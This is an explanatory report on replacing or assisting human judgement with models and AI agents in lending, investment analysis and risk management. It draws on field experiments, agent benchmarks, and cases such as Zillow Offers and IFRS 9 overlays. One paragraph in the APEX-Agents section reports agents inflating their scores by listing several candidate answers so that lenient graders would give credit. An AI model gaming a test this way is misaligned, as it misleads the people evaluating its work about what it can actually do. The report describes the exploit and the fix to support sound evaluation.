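Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report the cleanest test of replacing human underwriters with a machine. In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders launched a system that could make the whole lending decision, and ran it alongside its underwriters. Each application had an equal, random chance of going to the machine or to a person. The more detailed results in their 2021 conference presentation, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, cover about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

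Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more. This difference is partly based on estimates for loans that were still running, but it was almost the same among the roughly 82,000 loans that had finished. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) less likely to default, even though it charged 0.44 percentage points more interest.

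Higher interest with fewer defaults is surprising, because lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more. Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that underwriters wanted to win business. Several lenders bid for each loan and the dealer picks one, so an underwriter can win more often by asking for less interest than the risk warrants.

The lender's own rules made this easier to see. High-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, for example over $12,500 on a $10,000 car, needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Human underwriters funded a noticeably large number of risky loans just below that limit, and charged less for them. In that group, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years, and its profit advantage rose to 27.9%.

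The other explanation is the complexity of the loans. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and their outcomes harder to predict, people's results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. This runs against the common view that lenders should automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

The experiment does not show that people are bad at judging credit in general. The lender gave its underwriters guidelines that simplified the many risk factors, as Jansen and colleagues explain in the study's online appendix, and had them compete for business. Different guidelines or rewards might have narrowed the gap without a machine. Each side's results also cover only the auctions it won, and the machine presumably won a different mix of loans because it bid higher interest rates. Indarte (2021), who discussed the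 study at a conference, asked whether it applies elsewhere. More than one in five of these loans defaulted, far more than at an ordinary bank. Profit also measures only the benefit to the lender, and part of the gain came from borrowers paying higher rates.

Khoei's data provide a partial check on the results for safer borrowers. At two car-finance companies, Nissan's and Volkswagen's, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at particular credit scores, and borrowers just above and just below those scores were otherwise much alike. Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between automated and human decisions before the COVID-19 pandemic, although the automated loans did worse once it began. The pre-pandemic result agrees with Jansen and colleagues' finding that the machine has little advantage with low-risk borrowers, so the case for automating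 those loans rests on cost and speed.

### Letting people adjust the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether people who already use a model decide better if they have more freedom to depart from it. The lenders in the experiment were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they let business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to score customers from 0 to 100 and recommend a credit limit for each.

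At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended limits but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, so they mainly used their discretion to back customers they thought the model had underrated. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the others. Their customers' average credit score, measured by a separate company, rose by 2 to 3 points more.

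Nearly all of this improvement came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference with listed companies, or with private ones that were on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. It made payment performance worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for.

Orders grew by 68% more among suppliers with the slider, so they may have accepted those worse payers on purpose. Such a large figure over so short a period should be treated with caution, and the data do not show which customers placed the orders. But it illustrates a limit of the model, which predicted only late payment, while suppliers also care about sales. In the break-even formula, the model improved the estimate of *p*, but the suppliers were also thinking about *G*.

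Two months is too short to observe many real failures, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment measured the effect of somewhat more discretion, rather than comparing people with a machine. Even before it began, suppliers' lending differed from the recommended limits by 62% on average, so the group without the slider was also using plenty of judgement.

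### Why both results can hold

Jansen and colleagues found that a machine did better without people, while Costello and colleagues found that a model did better with more input from them. The two findings are compatible, partly because "hard case" meant something different in each. A hard case for the car lender was an applicant with a full but confusing file: a low score, large debts, an old bankruptcy and an irregular income. The difficulty was combining this information, which better calculation helps with. The hard case for the suppliers was a customer with almost nothing on record, where only more information helps.

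The people also had different relationships with the borrowers. A car underwriter deals with a dealer and may never speak to the borrower. A supplier sells to the same firm month after month, sees its orders shrink or grow, and loses its own goods if the firm doesn't pay. Suppliers also hear things that no credit bureau holds. Costello and colleagues quote a customer who promised a supplier that it would "eventually" pay, because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start.

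When the suppliers were competing for a customer, their discretion produced worse payers. This is similar to the result for the car underwriters, who were competing for every loan. A bank could therefore judge which experiment applies to its own lending by asking what its officers know that is not in the file, and what they gain from approving a loan.

### How incentives corrupt a model

People can also undermine a model by changing its inputs. Berg and colleagues (2013), cited by Jansen and colleagues, studied loan officers who manipulate the recorded facts about an applicant to get a loan approved. In a hypothetical case, the cut-off score is 600 and an applicant gets 592. An officer who earns a bonus for each loan could change the recorded income from 3,100 a month to 3,400, perhaps by counting some overtime, and see whether the new score passes. If it does, the bank's records will show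 that the model approved a qualified borrower and that nobody overrode it.

Mortgage lenders in the United States behaved similarly around a credit score of 620, above which they could more easily *securitise* loans (bundle them together and sell them to investors). According to Jansen and colleagues, Keys and colleagues found in 2010 that the number of loans jumped just above 620 and that these loans were more likely to default. When a cut-off is fixed, everybody knows exactly how good a borrower has to look.

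Securitisation can make a model's predictions inaccurate even if every fact in its data is true. Economists who studied the American mortgage boom before 2008 have argued that lenders who planned to sell their loans stopped collecting information that investors could not see. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants with the same score, interviews would reveal serious trouble in 100, such as a failing marriage or a job about to end. Of those 100, 40% would default, compared with 5% of the other 900. If the lender interviews everyone and rejects the 100, its records will show a 5% default rate, and a model trained on them will predict 5%. If the lender then relies on the model and drops the interviews, the default rate will rise to 8.5%. At the earlier illustrative gain of 4 per repaid loan and loss of 45 per default, loans to this group would now lose money on average.

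This result weakens the case for replacing people with a model that has matched their record, because the model's past accuracy may partly reflect screening that people did and never wrote down. Before letting the screeners go, a lender can test for this by running the model without the screening on a random share of applications, as the car lender in effect did.

Full automation at the lender removes the underwriter who skews the numbers, and Jansen and colleagues count this as an advantage. But someone still supplies the data, and in car lending that is the dealer, who has an interest in getting the loan approved so that the car sells.

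### Loan officers with a newer AI

In a more recent study of a more capable system, Chen and colleagues examined a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The lender then hired new officers and gave them the final say, mainly because the authorities had capped interest rates. The AI could no longer offset a high risk with a high rate, so it was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow.

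The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses language models and image recognition where they apply. It writes a report that recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the decision.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent about 162,000 yuan where the AI had suggested 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight more months to repay.

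The officers' involvement made almost no difference to profit. In a sample of about 18,500 loans, their decisions did better than the AI's recommendations in 52% of cases. On average, though, they did slightly worse, by 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few turned out very badly. In the worst cases the officers' terms did worse than the AI's by 27% of the loan, and in the best they did better by 11%.

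Nobody can observe what the AI's terms would have earned, so Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have repaid the same share of the loan at the AI's higher interest rate. This assumption probably overstates what the AI would have earned. The sample also contains only loans that the officers approved, so the comparison misses any benefit from the officers' refusing applicants whom the AI would have accepted.

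Officers added more profit when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a referral from an existing client. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets fell due. Tiredness also made their decisions a little worse at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. Together, measures of complexity and tiredness explained nearly four times as much of the variation in officers' contribution as measures of soft information did.

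In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly by how many of their loans defaulted as well as by how many they approved. After that, soft information added more to profit and most conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more harm. These are correlations at one company, though they match what the car lender's underwriters did at the 125% line. The value of people's judgement seems to depend in good part on how their employer rewards them.

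How employers ask staff to use AI may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations than when they simply accepted them, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### Does soft information need a person?

Bankers have traditionally defended the loan officer's role by pointing to *soft information*, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as numbers, such as the quality of a company's management. The argument was strong when models could use only numbers. Language models can now analyse a company's emails, reviews and contracts, as well as phone calls transcribed by software.

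Before these tools became common, Costello and colleagues distinguished between public soft information, which a machine can process, and private information that only the loan officer has, which a machine probably cannot use. Their results fit this distinction. Suppliers' extra discretion added nothing when the customer had a Facebook page, which made some soft information public. This does not prove that the model used the pages, because companies on social media may also be easier to judge in other ways. Still, information that is hard to express as a number is no longer usable only by people.

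The loan officers in Zhejiang contributed mostly private information. One noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another learned that a Shanghai company was financing a client's payments to suppliers, in a business worth about 50 million yuan a year. The details did not appear in the client's credit report. The AI had 20,000 variables but neither of these facts, because nobody had asked the borrowers about them before the meetings.

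Once an officer has typed such a note, however, the next version of the AI could be trained on it and thousands of others to estimate how much a son's promise is worth. It might weigh the promise better than an officer can late on a Friday. This evidence suggests that somebody has to collect soft information, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the lending decision.

AI systems may also take over collecting the information, since they can interview applicants by phone or video. But if applicants learn that mentioning a supportive son improves the result, they will start mentioning one whether or not it is true, and the remark will stop predicting anything. A human interviewer faces the same problem but can telephone the son, or visit the workshop to see whether the machines are running. An AI could order such checks too, though a person would have to make the visit. None of the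 lending experiments described here has compared an AI interviewer with a human one, so it remains unclear how much borrowers would reveal to each.

Banks rely most on soft information when they make large corporate loans, and these are also the loans for which evidence is hardest to get. CFA Institute's *AI Is Reshaping Bank Risk* (2026), an opinion piece by a practitioner, lists large credit approvals among the decisions that require human oversight. A language model can help to prepare an approval, for instance by comparing five years of accounts with what the managers told investors. It is harder to establish whether it could replace the credit committee. For example, a hypothetical bank with 300 such borrowers and a default rate of 1% a year would see about three defaults annually. It could take decades to learn whether the model or the committee was better at predicting them, whereas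 the car lender had 140,000 loans to learn from.

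## How well AI systems do investment analysis on their own

An investor, like a credit committee, must decide whether to put money into a business whose future is uncertain. Analysts do most of the preparatory work, and AI systems can now attempt nearly all of it.

An analyst studying a listed retailer starts by extracting figures such as revenue, debt and rent from its filings, the reports it must publish for investors. The analyst enters these in a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects profit and cash for several years and uses them to estimate the company's value. The analyst then forecasts earnings or the share price, and finally recommends whether to buy. An investment bank might use the same spreadsheet to advise a client on buying the whole company. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 58 financial and investment analysts, who spent a little under half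 their working time on core tasks of this kind. Financial modelling took up nearly a quarter of that core time, more than any other task.

The early steps of investment analysis are easier to check than the later ones. A figure taken from a filing can be checked immediately, but an earnings forecast can't be checked until the company reports its results. A recommendation is hard to judge even afterwards, because making or losing money on a purchase doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible. Most tests of AI therefore concentrate on the early steps.

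### An AI analyst before ChatGPT

The best-known comparison of human and machine forecasts is *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), which first circulated in 2021, before today's language models. Cao, Jiang and colleagues trained machine-learning models on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators to predict share returns. This "AI analyst" did better than most human analysts who covered the same companies.

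People kept an advantage where a forecast depended on knowledge of an institution, as it did for companies in financial distress and those whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents and brands. The machine did better where the information was clear but there was a lot of it. Analysts whose employers had invested in AI narrowed the gap once "alternative data", such as satellite pictures of car parks, became available. Part of the machine's lead therefore seems to have come from better data and tools.

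The researchers then gave the models the human analysts' forecasts as an extra input. They report in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) that the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years. Combining the two also substantially reduced extreme errors, which matter a great deal to an investor with a few large holdings.

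These gains are modest, since the analysts still did better than the combined model on about two forecasts in five. Brokers' analysts also tend to be optimistic, so a model could beat many of them by making lower forecasts, without finding any mispriced shares. Cao and colleagues call the combination "Man + Machine", but a model made the final forecast and people only supplied it with information, as the loan officers in Zhejiang could with their notes.

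### Questions about company filings

Newer systems can do more of the job. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gives agents questions it would expect a second- or third-year investment banking analyst to answer. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, 2025) presented the original test, on which the best models struggled to answer half the questions correctly. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64% on an updated version, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. The company then introduced a harder test, so later scores are lower.

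Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* contains 927 questions about public companies. An agent has up to two hours for each question and can use six tools, including a search of official filings, a calculator and a record of share prices. Three AI models grade each answer against a list of checks for that question. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that misses a dealbreaker scores zero, and one with other omissions loses some marks.

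In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, and no model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. By the end of August the top score was 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide to such tests. The June results varied widely by type of question:

| Type of question | Best score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis and general questions | Above 70% | Compare a quarter's results with the company's earlier guidance |
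| Disclosure and market analysis | Mid-60s | Relate a share-price move to the announced sale of a business |
| Adjustments and comparables | 45–50% | Put the figures of several companies on the same basis |
| Financial modelling and precedents | No more than 23% | Work out whether one fashion company could justify buying another |

Scores had risen by August, but the gap remained. The newsletter AI in Finance Meetup reported that the best models scored 82% on finding a number and calculating from it, but 35% on building a full valuation or buyout model. Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. As an illustration, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete a three-step task 86% of the time and a twenty-step task 36% of the time.

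Other errors have little to do with arithmetic. One sample question asks whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premium income on medical care. The AI replied that Centene as a whole had spent enough, but that some of its local plans had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. The graders expected a plain "no" for both years and deducted marks. If the Missouri figure is correct, some investors would prefer the AI's answer, depending on why they asked.

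Vals AI also ran a test of spreadsheet building, which it has since archived. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.7%, at about $16 a task. AI in Finance Meetup, discussing the August results, said the failures were in the spreadsheets' assumptions rather than their structure. Such errors are a problem for a bank because a formula still produces a result when its input is wrong.

### Tasks from an investment bank

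The APEX-Agents benchmark is closer to ordinary office work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create material for training and testing AI, had former bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. They produced emails, spreadsheets and slides, with an average of 172 files for each banking project. An agent receives a short request, such as a change to a valuation, and must find what it needs in the files. Experienced professionals estimated that the banking tasks would take them about 1.4 hours each. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every criterion on its first attempt.

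Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a sample task in which the agent edits an existing model of a merger. The agent must change two assumptions and then calculate how the deal would affect each company's shareholders under two bid premiums and two levels of cash payment. It fails if any of the eight resulting percentages is wrong in the second decimal place.

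Scores have risen quickly. In January 2026, the best agents completed 27.3% of the banking tasks, and the best across all three professions completed 24.0%. By September, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of the banking tasks. In mid-November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% across the three professions, plus or minus 4.3 points. Banking may still be below that average. Before Mercor revised the test in September, the best banking score was 55.7%, compared with about 67% or 68% in the other two professions, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.

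Better agents account for only part of the rise. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say that Mercor kept 80 tasks for each profession and made them clearer, which raised scores overall. Mercor had also published all 480 original tasks with their answers in January, so developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Scores also depend on how the test is run. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which reports an independent run, warns against comparing its scores directly with Mercor's, because Mercor lets the models reason for as long as they can and uses newer software.

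In July, Mercor discovered that some agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one correct answer. For example, a value based on the average price of similar companies may differ from one based on the median, and an agent could report both. This worked because the graders checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in the response. A banker would normally have to choose, so the revised test gives no credit for hedging. The project's files now include the information needed to choose, often in an email about the firm's preferred methods.

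Agents often fail because they do not look for that email. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's messages in only about 15% of their runs, although their instructions said that useful information might be there. Other agents searched on one attempt but not on the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent in September, but even it completed only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. A bank that tested an agent once on a sample deal would therefore learn little about how the agent would handle the same deal again.

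It is unclear how people would score. Mercor's experts repeated 96 of the original tasks to confirm that they were feasible and to time them, but Vidgen and colleagues give no human pass rate. A tired junior banker might also get one of eight percentages wrong. Mercor claims that senior analysts still outperform agents at precise modelling. That may be true, but the company offers no figures and sells the services of such experts.

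### Why tests on past data flatter language models

None of these tasks requires an agent to predict how a share will perform. Investors usually backtest a forecasting method by giving it the information available on some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This test is reasonably fair for a conventional model trained only on data from before that date, but much less fair for a large language model, because its training text may contain the outcome.

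Suppose that in 2026 a researcher tells a model to imagine it is February 2020 and asks whether to buy airline shares. The model advises against it, which is correct, since the shares collapsed in the pandemic. The researcher cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model analysed the airlines' debts well or drew on the thousands of articles about the collapse in its training data.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested for such memorisation directly in 2025 by asking a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. As *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises their findings, the model often reproduced the values almost exactly if they dated from before its training cutoff, the point at which its training data ended. The researchers also tried two common remedies, telling the model to use only information from before a certain date and masking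 details that could identify what the data described, but neither prevented recall. Masking may fail because a company's figures and line of business can identify it even without its name.

This problem makes a good backtest result hard to interpret. A bad result is still useful, because a model that picks poor investments despite possibly having read about the outcome is unlikely to do better without that information. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out a statistical framework for such research and argues that economists can manage the problem through their choice of model and research design. The simplest way is to use a model with a known training cutoff and test it only on later events, but there are very few such events for the newest models.

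### Live tests and luck

Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by asking about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic statistics before governments publish the official figures. In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) gave ten AI agents $100,000 each, with the same tools, borrowing terms and live market data, and let them trade continuously.

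Agents in a live test like this cannot do well by remembering outcomes, but over a few months their results mostly reflect luck. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose ten agents have no skill and their yearly returns typically differ from the market's by 20 percentage points in either direction. Over six months, the typical difference would be about 14 points. If their results were independent, the luckiest of the ten would on average finish about 22 points ahead of the market. A skilled agent with an edge of 5 points a year would gain only 2.5 points from it on average in that time. It would take more than sixty years of such results to distinguish this edge from luck with the confidence researchers usually require.

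Ten agents trading at the same time also face the same market conditions. If prices rose throughout the test, the agent that borrowed most would probably come first without having been tested in a crash.

Evidence of an agent's skill builds up faster when it makes thousands of small, unrelated trades, because good and bad luck then largely cancel out. So a bank can test AI most quickly on short-term trading, where it already lets algorithms act by themselves. For longer-term investments, a historical test can cover many decisions, but the model may remember how they turned out. A live test avoids that problem but covers too few decisions to show much about the model's skill.

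### What banks have deployed

Banks have adopted these systems mainly to prepare analysis. Investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citigroup use Felix, an agent made by the start-up Rogo, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*. Rogo's chief executive, Gabriel Stengel, claims that Felix produced a first draft of a 24-page buyout presentation within 25 minutes, and that this would normally have taken days. He did not say how long the bankers then spent correcting it.

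Rogo's Felix can open a bank's own spreadsheet, bring in new data, extend the forecast by a year and update the charts, according to 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026). If projected cash flow for 2027 turns negative, it can trace the formulas back to the assumptions responsible and suggest changes. Banks can also link several agents, so that one drafts the sale documents, another values the company and a third looks for possible buyers. Most of this description appears to come from Rogo itself. Its funding announcement, Rogo (2026), claims more than 35,000 users at over 250 institutions but gives no error rates. The announcement also lists J.P. Morgan Growth Equity Partners as an investor, so JPMorgan's use of the product is not entirely independent evidence of its quality.

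Other banks and suppliers are moving in the same direction. Goldman Sachs is developing agents with Anthropic, and most JPMorgan employees use its in-house generative AI tool, according to NDTV's *Wall Street's New AI Gurus Are Charging $25,000 A Day*. Goldman also runs Marquee, which gives institutional clients market data and analytical tools but leaves the investment decision to them. In September, Lucy (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* that OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT that connects GPT-6 Astra to databases of private companies. In July, Almazora (2026) described large American banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

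A person still approves the AI's work in the accounts that describe approval. OpenAI, promoting a similar product by Model ML, describes a finance professional checking the assumptions, sources and message before sharing the work. Citigroup presents the agent it developed with Google for wealthy clients as a supplement to its human advisers. JPMorgan and Goldman, as mentioned earlier, similarly have a policy of not letting AI decide trades by itself. The checks may not be thorough, however, and some executives worry that junior bankers who no longer build the models will not learn to check them.

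### From a correct spreadsheet to an investment

Suppose an agent completes 84% of its tasks correctly, and a person would need 82 minutes for each, the average time that Mercor's experts took in their trial. If checking the agent's work takes 30 minutes and the person redoes the 16% that fail, the average task takes about 43 minutes of human time, a saving of nearly half. This assumes that the checker finds every error. Without a checker, about one spreadsheet in six would reach the client with an error, so an agent that is an excellent assistant can still be far too inaccurate to replace anyone.

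The scores also don't measure how much an error would cost. If the answer is 36.83%, exact grading treats 36.84% and 3.68% as equally wrong, although the first would make no difference to a deal and the second might ruin it. Before delegating, a bank would need to know how often an agent makes mistakes that serious, and neither Vals AI nor Mercor publishes that figure.

These tests exclude judgement by design, so higher scores would not fill the largest gap. Vals AI requires every question to have one correct answer, with "no room for competing interpretations". Its question about the fashion companies supplies the assumptions on savings, margins and value. Mercor's banking tasks include valuations, merger models and sensitivity tables, but none of the categories covers deciding whether to do the deal. Even if an agent scored 100%, somebody would still have to choose whether it should value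 a company at a discount rate of 7% or 9%.

Part of what bankers call judgement can be automated. When Mercor put the firm's preference for an average or a median in an email, some agents found it and applied it, although the choice had seemed to need an experienced professional. Banks could write down many more of their conventions. People may keep an advantage in work that brings everything together, such as complete research reports. AllMind's guide cites a benchmark of such reports in which professional analysts scored 2.84 for quality on a four-point scale and AI systems scored 2.31. Agents have closed larger gaps within a year.

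Even a perfect forecast doesn't determine how much of the client's money to risk. If the client has decided that in advance, a bank could in principle delegate the rest of the decision to an AI agent, but it would have as little evidence of the agent's performance as it does with large corporate loans. After a decade, a fund that buys three companies a year and holds each for five years would have only about fifteen completed investments on which to compare the agent with its own partners.

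## What volatile markets do to automated decisions

A bank's past results, however many it collects, are good evidence about its next decision only while conditions stay roughly the same. In finance, conditions can change within a week. Such a change can make a model's estimate wrong. It can also lead many firms to trade on similar estimates at once, which moves prices further.

### When old relationships break

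A model learns how variables moved together in the past. Suppose a lender's records show that card defaults run at 1%, plus 0.4 percentage points for every point of unemployment. A model fitted to those records would predict a default rate of 2.4% at 3.5% unemployment and 6.9% at 14.7%. The formula is illustrative, but American unemployment did rise from about 3.5% to 14.7% between February and April 2020. Defaults did not rise with it. The government sent households money, lenders let many borrowers postpone payments, and Americans missed fewer card payments than before. Earlier recessions brought many job losses but never so much help, so fitting the model more closely to records of them would not have corrected the forecast.

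Economists call this a *regime change*, meaning that the same variables are now related in a different way. The error can also make a model too optimistic, which may be why the automated car loans in Khoei's data did worse than the human-approved ones once the pandemic began.

Relationships between prices can break too. Suppose a bank splits a portfolio equally between two assets, each with a *volatility* (the typical size of its daily price movements) of 1%. If the assets move independently, a loss on one often coincides with a gain on the other, and the portfolio's volatility is only

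√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71%.

In a panic, investors sell both assets to raise cash. If the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always moved together, the volatility becomes

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.97%.

The portfolio is now more than a third riskier, although neither asset has become more volatile. A model fitted to calm years would still estimate the risk at 0.71%.

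American supervisors expect banks to monitor whether a model still works, but the evidence can arrive slowly. A trading desk gets new prices every second, while a lender with 1,000 loans that expects 20 defaults a year may have to wait the whole year to learn that there were 30. Chance alone would produce at least that many in about one year in fifty, so the lender would have good reason to suspect the model. By then, it would already have used the model to make another year's loans.

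### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs an American property website, used to buy homes for cash, repair them and resell them. This business, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting each home's resale price months ahead. For example, a company that expects to resell a home for $420,000 might subtract $15,000 for repairs, $20,000 for other costs and $5,000 for profit, and offer the owner $380,000. If the home sells for 5% less than forecast, the $5,000 profit becomes a $16,000 loss.

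House prices had risen very fast during the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It then concluded that it had paid too much. Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it had bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow had 8,200 more homes under contract by then. Zillow closed the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

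When Zillow paused purchases in October, it blamed a shortage of workers to repair the homes. Two weeks later its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) also attributed the failure to overpaying in a "frothy" market. The labour shortage was probably real as well, since Zillow reported in its results that its capacity to renovate and resell homes was limited. Delays leave more time for a forecast to go wrong.

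Barton blames the forecasts, but Zillow's announcement does not describe how its software and staff arrived at each offer, so it does not show how far the model itself was at fault. Managers, not the model, decided how much to stake on the forecasts, and they chose to grow fast before resales could confirm the prices. Revenue from Zillow Offers was more than six times what it had been a year earlier, and the company was buying three homes for each one it sold.

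Home-buying companies also had to allow for owners who knew things about their homes that were missing from the model. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so that the model is right on average. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the homes the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average. If the errors double to 10% in an unsettled market and acceptance rates stay the same, the average overpayment will double to 5%. Testing the model on all homes would not reveal this problem, because the loss depends on which owners accept.

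People had time to intervene in this case. A rule to stop buying once unsold homes reached a set number would have limited the loss, whatever was wrong with the forecasts.

### Overlays on modelled loan losses

Banks faced a similar problem estimating loan losses during the pandemic, and many corrected their models by hand. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans, banks make provisions before borrowers default. The standard sorts loans into three stages (performing, underperforming and non-performing), and provisions rise with each stage.

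Suppose a bank has lent €500 million to hotels. Its model expects 2% of the loans to default and the bank to lose 40% of each, so the bank sets aside €4 million. Then governments close the hotels. The bank's staff have no data on such a closure, but they judge that defaults could triple to 6%, which would raise losses to €12 million, so they add an overlay of €8 million.

Banks kept using large overlays for later shocks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks, reported that in the third quarter of 2022 banks had set aside €4.30 for every €1,000 of loans in the first two stages. Overlays made up €1.20 of that. Their share of these provisions ranged from zero at some banks to well over 70% at others, with a median of 27%.

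Some of that variation reflects different loans and models, and some may reflect peer pressure. Delano quotes a remark that some French banks use overlays to avoid being too far from other banks. People correcting a model can therefore copy their peers, much as traders do in a market.

It is hard to say whether the overlays were right. Far fewer European borrowers defaulted in 2020 and 2021 than banks had feared, largely because governments guaranteed loans and supported wages, so many banks had set aside more than they needed. But a provision covers losses that might happen, and a bank that prepared for a one-in-five chance of disaster was not necessarily wrong if the disaster didn't come. As with overrides of single loans, a bank can judge its overlays only if it records the reasons for them and compares a large number of them with later defaults.

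ECB supervisors have criticised banks for doing too little about new risks and for handling them badly. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave the example of a trade disruption that hurts exporters but hardly affects national output. She said in Business Day's *Many eurozone banks drag feet on loan loss provisions* (2024) that ignoring such differences underestimates the risk of default. Adding a single percentage across the whole portfolio would not help much, because it would not show which borrowers were in danger. The review behind the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) led to numerous findings about weaknesses at individual banks.

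Banks can instead put the adjustment inside the model. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a paper by the consultancy d-fine, lists ways to do this, such as adding a scenario or raising the default rate for one industry. In the hotel example, staff would enter 6% as the default rate instead of adding €8 million at the end. They would still be using judgement, but other people could see the assumption and test it.

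Overlays also let managers smooth profits, by building them up in good quarters and releasing them in bad ones. According to d-fine, which has an interest in selling better models, some European banks still hold overlays at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, which leaves substantial room for smoothing. The banks may have good reasons for keeping them, since wars and trade disputes followed the pandemic.

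The timing of provisions also matters to the economy, because if many banks raise them at once, they all have less capital to support new loans. This effect was limited during the pandemic. The share of provisions against underperforming loans rose from 9.2% in early 2020 to 13.7% by mid-2021, but total provisions rose only modestly and mostly at well-capitalised banks, according to slides by the ECB economist Behn. He remained concerned about what would happen if banks suddenly moved many loans into the underperforming category at the same time.

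### A limit that forces a sale

In markets, firms that act together can cause losses much faster. A bank with a portfolio worth 100 million and a daily volatility of 1% might allow a VaR of 3 million. If returns follow a bell curve, the loss exceeds 2.33 times the volatility on 1% of days. The 99% VaR is therefore

2.33 × 1% × 100 million = 2.33 million,

which is within the limit. If volatility rises to 3%, the VaR is about 7 million. To get back under 3 million, the bank can keep only 3 / (2.33 × 3%), or about 43 million, and must sell the other 57%. The table shows the same calculation at other volatilities (all amounts are illustrations, in millions).

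| Daily volatility | VaR of a 100 million portfolio | Most the bank may hold | Share it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 129 | None |
| 2% | 4.7 | 64 | 36% |
| 3% | 7.0 | 43 | 57% |
| 4% | 9.3 | 32 | 68% |

Selling may be prudent for one bank. Suppose that each 200 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. A bank that sells 57 million alone lowers the price by about 0.3%. But if twenty banks have the same portfolio, model and limit, they sell 1,140 million together and the price falls by 5.7%. Each bank then loses about 2.5 million on its remaining holdings, almost as much as the VaR limit was meant to allow on all but the worst days. A bank that had estimated its effect on prices from days when it sold alone would not have expected this loss.

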